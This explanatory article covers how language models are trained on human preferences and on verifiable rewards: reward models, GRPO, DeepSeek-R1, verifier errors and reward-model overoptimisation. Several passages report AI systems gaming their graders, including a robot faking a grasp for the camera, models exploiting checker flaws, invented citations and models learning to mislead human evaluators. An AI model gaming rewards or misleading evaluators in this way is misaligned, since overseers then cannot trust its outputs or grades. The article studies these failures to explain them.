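# Training AI on human feedback: checkable answers, contested questions and the reliability of model opinions

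## How language models are trained on grades, and the kinds of question they are graded on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the system to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF is a standard stage in building chat assistants. A later method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scores answers by checking whether they are correct instead of predicting which ones people would prefer. Both methods need a grader to score answers during training, which can be a person, a program or another model. What the system can learn from a grade depends on what the grader could know.

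### Pretraining and demonstrations

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make a very large collection of existing text as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, credit pretraining with the model's general command of language, its factual knowledge and some ability to reason.

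Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. An assistant should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it half the time. Pretraining also does not produce a model that reliably answers questions. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to write a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. This was a plausible continuation because such requests can appear together in lists of writing exercises.

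The usual next step is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers continue next-token training on those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this and used about 13,000 prompts to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Good demonstrations are slow to write, and imitating them is an imprecise way to learn. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that imitation makes no distinction between important errors, such as invented facts, and unimportant ones, such as a slightly different choice of synonym. Choosing the better of two answers takes less effort than writing one, and people can often do it without being able to write either answer themselves.

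### From comparisons to a score

For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, such as marks out of ten, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

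Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A difference in Elo ratings predicts the chance of winning a chess game in much the same way. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

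The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the demonstrations averaged 0. A high reward means that people would prefer this answer to the alternatives, which may all be bad or false.

The gap between two answers' rewards depends on the proportion of graders who pick each one. If 70% of graders pick A over B, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether the other 30% misread the question, did not know the answer or cared about something else. The standard model gives each answer a single reward, which assumes that graders all want the same thing. Liu and colleagues list this assumption among the method's statistical problems.

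### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers no longer need a person for every answer. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels at all), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The training objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

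Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its starting probability. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

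The reward model only approximates people's judgements. It was trained on comparisons between answers from models close to the starting one, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues say that one purpose of the β penalty is to keep the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The other is to keep the answers varied, so that the model does not collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained a model to continue text in a positive tone, relied on the penalty because optimising the score without it would have led to incoherent text.

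The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues state as:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the probability that the starting model gave to an answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute that sum for real text, so training only approximates the solution. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Under the same assumptions about preferences, DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

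The result depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is higher by 1, which corresponds to 73% of graders preferring B. The solution then gives B a probability of 12% with β = 5, 45% with β = 0.5 and 99.96% with β = 0.1. So strong optimisation (a small β) can turn a moderate majority among graders into near-unanimity in the model's answers, whether or not the majority was right.

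*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as an update of belief, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. The analogy is good as long as the evidence in RLHF is understood to be about what graders prefer. It is evidence about the world only to the extent that their preferences follow the facts.

### Where the method came from

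RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for a chore like scrambling an egg it is not clear how to write one in terms of a robot's sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour without necessarily being able to demonstrate it. Graders watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. About 900 such choices, made in under an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Over the same period the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than a person could judge in that time, so a reward model trained on the graders' choices had to score it instead.

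OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the work, includes a hand-written reward function for the backflip, so it is a slight overstatement to use the backflip, as people often do, as an example of a goal that people can judge but cannot write down. The function took the researchers two hours to write and it works, though its flip is much less elegant than the one that came from comparisons. The announcement also describes a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the people watching the clips gave it credit. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

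Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language two years later, aiming to learn tasks "defined only by human judgment". Their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told graders to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, but some graders checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, so the models may simply have learned to pass that check.

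Stiennon and colleagues kept in much closer contact with their graders and collected over 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Graders preferred summaries from their smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that had learned only from demonstrations, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues later trained an assistant, InstructGPT, and reported that graders preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. About 57% of the prompts in their comparison data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or the answer to a question.

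Researchers invented RLHF for tasks that had no answer key, although people often say, too simply, that training from feedback works only where there is a right answer to check against.

### When a preference carries information about truth

RLHF does not need checkable answers, but its grades track truth only where the graders know the truth or can look it up. One of InstructGPT's clearest gains came on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the prompt contains everything the answer needs. On these tasks it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. A careful grader can also check these answers against the source and spot anything it does not support.

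InstructGPT can hedge even when a question has a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replies that there is no way to predict this accurately, then lists factors such as the density of the cannonball. The pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told graders to reward epistemic humility. Graders may have tended to favour answers that hedged, which taught the reward model to favour hedging whether or not it was deserved.

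They also told graders to skip prompts for which they lacked the expertise, although some graders used a translation service to assess simple instructions in languages they could not speak. Skipping keeps guesses out of the data, but difficult questions can still enter training. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model scores every answer the language model writes. When few or no people felt able to grade answers on a subject, the reward model has to extrapolate from whatever made answers on other subjects look good. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and do not claim that it fits the model to human values in general.

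In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grade records whether an answer is correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method and used it as a last stage of training, after demonstrations and preferences, giving a reward only when a check confirmed that the answer was correct. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, compares two prompts. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost requires judging its clarity and completeness, while scoring the sum of the primes below 20 requires comparing the answer with 77. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) observes that RLVR and RLHF differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm. RLVR is largely why training strongly favours questions with an answer key, but developers still use a large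 amount of RLHF on the reasoning models they train heavily on verifiable rewards.

### Four kinds of question

How much a grade can teach about truth depends on the question, and it helps to have names for the main cases.

| Kind of question | What the grader faces | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable question | The grader can establish the answer quickly and with little dispute | How many days are there between 3 March and 19 June? |
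| Hard-to-check question | A correct answer exists, but the grader cannot establish it at the time of grading | Will this flat sell for more in two years than it would today? |
| Judgement task | Only experts can assess the quality of the work, and no outcome settles the matter soon | Which of these two history dissertations makes the better argument? |
| Contested question | Informed people disagree, at least partly because their values differ | Should the town close its high street to cars? |

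Whether a question is checkable depends on who is grading it and when. A pharmacist with a reference book can check whether two medicines are safe to take together, but a contractor with thirty seconds and no training would find it hard. The question about the flat becomes checkable in two years, long after the developers have finished training the model. But more time or expertise may not settle a contested question, because two people can agree about every effect of closing the high street and still weigh the shopkeepers' losses against the quieter pavements differently.

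Many real questions are of more than one kind, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The current rate is checkable. The effect of a given rise on employment over the next five years is hard to check, and economists have to judge which existing studies deserve most weight. Whether higher pay for most low-wage workers would justify some of them losing their jobs is a question of values, and would remain one even if economists all agreed. A grader who compares two answers to this question gives a single preference covering all of these parts. If one answer has better evidence on employment and the other reaches the conclusion the grader already favours, the reward model receives the grader's choice but no record of which consideration decided it.

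## Training on answers a program can check

RLVR keeps RLHF's training objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. For a maths problem, the verifier is usually a short program that finds the final answer in the model's response and compares it with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The verifier typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

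### One training step

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm then turns each reward r_i into an advantage A_i, which compares it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

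Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable, with a stronger adjustment when the advantage is further from zero. A clipping rule stops the algorithm from moving a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%, since the model wrote the answer.

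| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all 8 answers are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This matters most for hard problems. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of 8 will contain a correct answer, and the computation spent on the other 92% is wasted.

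*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes two later variants of the algorithm. DAPO filters out groups in which every answer earned the same reward. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. That division magnifies the updates from lopsided groups because their standard deviation is smaller (0.33 with 1 of 8 answers correct, compared with 0.5 with 4 of 8).

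An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so using the group's average instead saves a lot of memory. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so if a model reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, training reinforces both mistakes.

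### DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3

Unlike a reward model, an answer key stays reliable on unfamiliar text. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77, however strange the working that leads to it. Once somebody has written the key and the checking program, each check also takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, no matter who runs it. Developers can therefore train against an answer key for much longer than against a reward model.

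Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this publicly on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1*. Their company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, applied GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters without first training it on demonstrations. The model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question during training. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, so the program graded about 5.3 million answers, far more than InstructGPT's contractors could have.

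R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer among several attempts. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work, with a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait". Nobody had written demonstrations of this behaviour for it, but the behaviour had some basis in the pretraining text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

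R1-Zero had weaknesses that its reward did not address. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did less well at writing and general questions. To make the finished model, R1, the company added demonstrations and a second stage of reinforcement learning that included reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but the model had already been through a long training stage on mathematics. Comparing the 10,400 steps on rules with the 400 on preferences gives a rough idea of how much longer a model can be trained on checkable answers, though the difference reflects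 one company's judgement rather than a measured limit.

Lambert and colleagues had used RLVR on a smaller scale for Tülu 3, a family of open models. They assembled 29,946 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. RLVR was the last stage of training and brought modest gains. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, which is harder. Its average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5, and its average over all benchmarks rose only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.8.

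They also tried adding the reward model's score to the check, which made the results noisier. They found that over-optimisation still happens with verifiable rewards, since models that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores. Some of the smaller models reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere. The answer key stays correct throughout training, but it covers only a few of the things developers want from the model.

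### Whether RLVR creates ability

R1-Zero's rise on AIME may mean that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy and pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

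Pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model (the model before RLVR) solves each of them on 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would have a 99.4% chance of solving each at least once, while the trained model would solve only the first.

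Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RLVR models solved more problems with one attempt, but base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

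Luck accounts for little of the base models' coverage, even though a model with 256 tries may stumble on a correct number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, although that sample is tiny. They also found that the trained model's answers were already fairly probable under the base model, but that comparison used only two problems.

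The training objective does not require this loss of coverage. In the exact solution in the previous section, a reward of 1 or 0 multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. No problem becomes harder to solve, and the correct answers keep their relative proportions. The narrowing presumably occurs because training samples only a few answers per question and an update made for one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, which fits that explanation, but the base model still had greater coverage.

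By contrast, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of R1, a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts both were given, so it had apparently learned new ways of solving problems.

*DeepSeek-R1* partly agrees with Yue and colleagues, since it says that reinforcement learning unlocked substantial potential already in the pretrained model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the other side. A curriculum puts training problems in order of difficulty. This could help with groups in which every answer is wrong, because a model that has mastered easier problems is more likely to get an occasional harder one right, which gives it something to learn from. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggest that longer training, better exploration or interaction over many turns might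 go further. Their experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit for larger systems trained since.

How much the dispute matters depends on whether a verifier is available when the model is in use. With a good test suite, a user can sample 256 programs and keep one that passes, so even a model that rarely succeeds is useful. A user who can't check the answers has no way to pick the right one out of 256, so raising the success rate of a single answer from 5% to 90% is about as useful to them as a new ability.

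### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also produced gains of 15 points or more. The gain from random rewards is surprising because right and wrong answers then have the same average advantage, zero, so the model should learn nothing about mathematics.

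*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to the clipping rule. With a limit of 20%, the rule never blocks an upward push on a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% rise would take the probability above 1. It blocks downward pushes once the probability has fallen to 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.02 is limited in both directions, at 0.024 and 0.016. Random pushes therefore tend to favour whatever the model already does often. In Qwen2.5-Math, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which is associated with correct answers in that model.

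*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500's problems when given the first 60% of each one, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On newly made problems, only correct rewards consistently improved performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training on spurious rewards shifts the model towards retrieving stored answers.

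*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account. Gupta and Joshi summarise it as arguing that the bias is too small to matter and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. The paper also points out that Shao and colleagues left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can change the starting score a lot. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar problem with several reinforcement learning papers, whose reported scores differ from those in official releases or standardised tests. If the starting score is too low, training can look impressive merely by teaching the model to format its answers.

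The mechanism is still uncertain, but memorisation and formatting together probably explain much of the gain. Gupta and Joshi report that the gain largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the effect also depends on how far pretraining has gone. Early versions of a model barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and in mid-training some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so any ability they bring out was already in the model.

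This also affects how much weight to put on other results, because of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Yue and colleagues also relied mainly on Qwen models, and a base model that has memorised problems would do well with 256 attempts. But they saw the same pattern with Llama and on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of their results.

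### Where checks break

Many exam questions don't have a simple answer that a program can check with rules. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined a large collection of Chinese exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, had single-term numerical answers that rules can verify. The reference answers in their maths test sets averaged between 34 and 54 words, while those in the GSM8K benchmark are a single number.

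Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. A program that compares text may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually with some difference in language, formatting or notation. In another audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Models can adapt to such errors. In one experiment, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

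A language model can do the comparison instead, and will usually recognise that NaCl and sodium chloride are the same. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such verifiers on 3,989 expert-level science and maths questions with answers that people had already marked. In one setting, a verifier trained for the job judged 83% of the maths answers correctly but accepted only 54% of the correct ones. A small general-purpose model accepted 92% of the correct ones but judged only 78% of all the answers correctly, because it also accepted more wrong ones.

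Programming tests tend to accept too much, since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to include. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, by a factor of 80 lowered measured success rates by as much as 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, an attacker allowed several tries could get a patch known to be wrong past the tests in 28.5% of sampled tasks. Having a model write better tests does not easily fix this, because in the same study 61.9% of the tests written that way were defective and rejected the correct patch.

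With formal proofs, the gap between what the program checks and what people want is narrower. The proof checker Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Checking only a final answer also reveals little about the reasoning. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether each example got the right label. One trained model listed the labels individually instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

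Some simple arithmetic shows when errors matter. Say a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. A wrong answer then earns a reward of a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so the gap between them is:

J = 1 − a − b

If errors are random, learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is 0 and goes backwards when J is negative. Models can tolerate a surprising amount of this. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, so the formula does not predict every model's behaviour. (And MATH-500 is the same benchmark that Qwen models appear to have partly memorised.)

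Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. A few of the model's answers happened to contain the word and earned a reward, so training made such answers more common, and each round gave the model more of them to learn from. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In a similar case with a language model as the checker, training led 94% of responses to consist only of the phrase "Thought Process:".

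A low error rate measured before training is therefore only weak reassurance. If the model finds a fault that affects one answer in a thousand at the start, that fault may affect most answers later. Leaky tests do not always cause harm, though. In another programming experiment, they inflated the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on separate problems, because the model had not learned to produce the errors on demand.

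### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule about all this. The "verifier's law", as Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, puts it, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
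2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing.

Andrej Karpathy, also an AI researcher, gives three conditions in *Verifiability* for a model to be able to practise a task. The task must be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). He compares this with early computing, when the easiest jobs to automate were those whose steps somebody could specify exactly. Both writers expect progress to be jagged, with AI far stronger on verifiable tasks than on others.

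Only Wei's list requires an agreed right answer. Karpathy counts time spent watching videos as a verifiable target, and it meets all three of his conditions because software can measure it automatically. It fails Wei's first condition because people do not agree that the video that keeps them watching longest is the best one. Training on a measurable target like this can be very effective without making the system more accurate about anything.

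Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore worked mostly on tasks with good checks, which leaves few attempts at hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The second half of the law is also hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved task was not solvable.

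The experiment by Su and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, because it held the questions and the starting model fixed and changed only the verifier. One version used a crude rule that looked for the reference answer inside the response, and the other used a small language model trained to compare the two. With 20,000 training questions across many subjects, accuracy was 26.2% with the rule and 30.8% with the model verifier. With 100,000 questions, accuracy fell to 16.9% with the rule and rose to 35.0% with the model verifier, so a poor check can make additional training harmful. The comparison somewhat favours the model verifier, which had learned from the judgements of the same larger model that marked the final test. However, that larger model agreed closely with GPT-4o, a model from another company.

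"Proportional" is too strong, however. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. And neither list of conditions mentions what the model can already do. A guess at the password behind a scrambled record is quick to check, and the right answer is undisputed, but a guess with one wrong letter scores no better than any other wrong guess. Every answer in every group is wrong, so GRPO has no differences in score to learn from. Wei's fifth condition helps if near misses can earn partial credit. It holds for Wei's favourite example, Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests solutions to one problem at a time, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. Each arrangement can be scored by the size of its outer hexagon, so a slightly smaller one counts as progress.

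The law is best read as a useful summary of what has worked so far. Under the law, verifiability is also something people can change. Answers to a competition problem become trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, and a program becomes much quicker to review once it has good tests. Other tasks stay slow to check however much people prepare. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to suggest but would take years to test.

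## When an answer exists but the person grading cannot tell

It can take years to test whether a diet is good for people, but the question still has an answer. Many ordinary tasks are like this on a smaller scale. A grader with a few minutes has to score a long program without finding out whether it contains a bug, or a summary of a book without finding out whether it matches the book. The grade then depends on how correct the answer looks.

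An answer can look more correct because it is better, or because it has features that graders associate with good answers, such as confident wording, references or agreement with what they already think. The reward is the same in both cases. Early in training, correctness and appearance tend to improve together, because a model that makes obvious mistakes scores higher once it stops making them. When few mistakes remain that a grader would notice, most further gains in reward come from appearance.

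*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses the example of invented references, which seem real until somebody looks them up. Checking them is "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip". Even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone, training can reinforce convincing references that nobody checks, in the same way that it reinforced the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment.

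### Too much optimisation against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's score diverges from true quality as a language model is optimised to raise that score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold model's score, which they treated as the measure of true quality.

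They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how fast the gains shrink (this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The best of 60,000 is worse, although the small reward model scores it higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up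 to n = 60,000.

Gold scores were higher when the reward model was larger or was trained on more comparisons. The KL penalty, which earlier researchers had relied on to keep answers sensible, did no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the curve. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better in true quality on average, so the noise halves the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score length highly in general, and training will push answers to lengths where longer is no longer better.

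Later work has found similar curves with other training methods and qualified the original result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. But an imperfect reward does not always produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which does no harm because only differences in reward matter. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy among the best answers is what matters, because optimisation leads to those answers.

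Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

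More comparisons in a single round bring diminishing gains too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when the KL divergence may not exceed K. It grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

Once K is larger than log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more true improvement and risks over-optimisation. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the best gold score followed √(log M) closely. Taken at face value, 500 times as many comparisons raise the attainable gain by only about 40%. (A curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.)

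These experiments all use another model's judgement to measure quality. They capture the gap between a reward model and the graders it imitates, which more data or a bigger reward model can narrow. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between what graders choose and what they want. A reward model that predicted graders perfectly would still reproduce all their mistakes.

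### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this second gap by giving human evaluators tasks with known answers and hiding the answers from them. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

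For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from people's evaluations of that task, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59, against 0.63).

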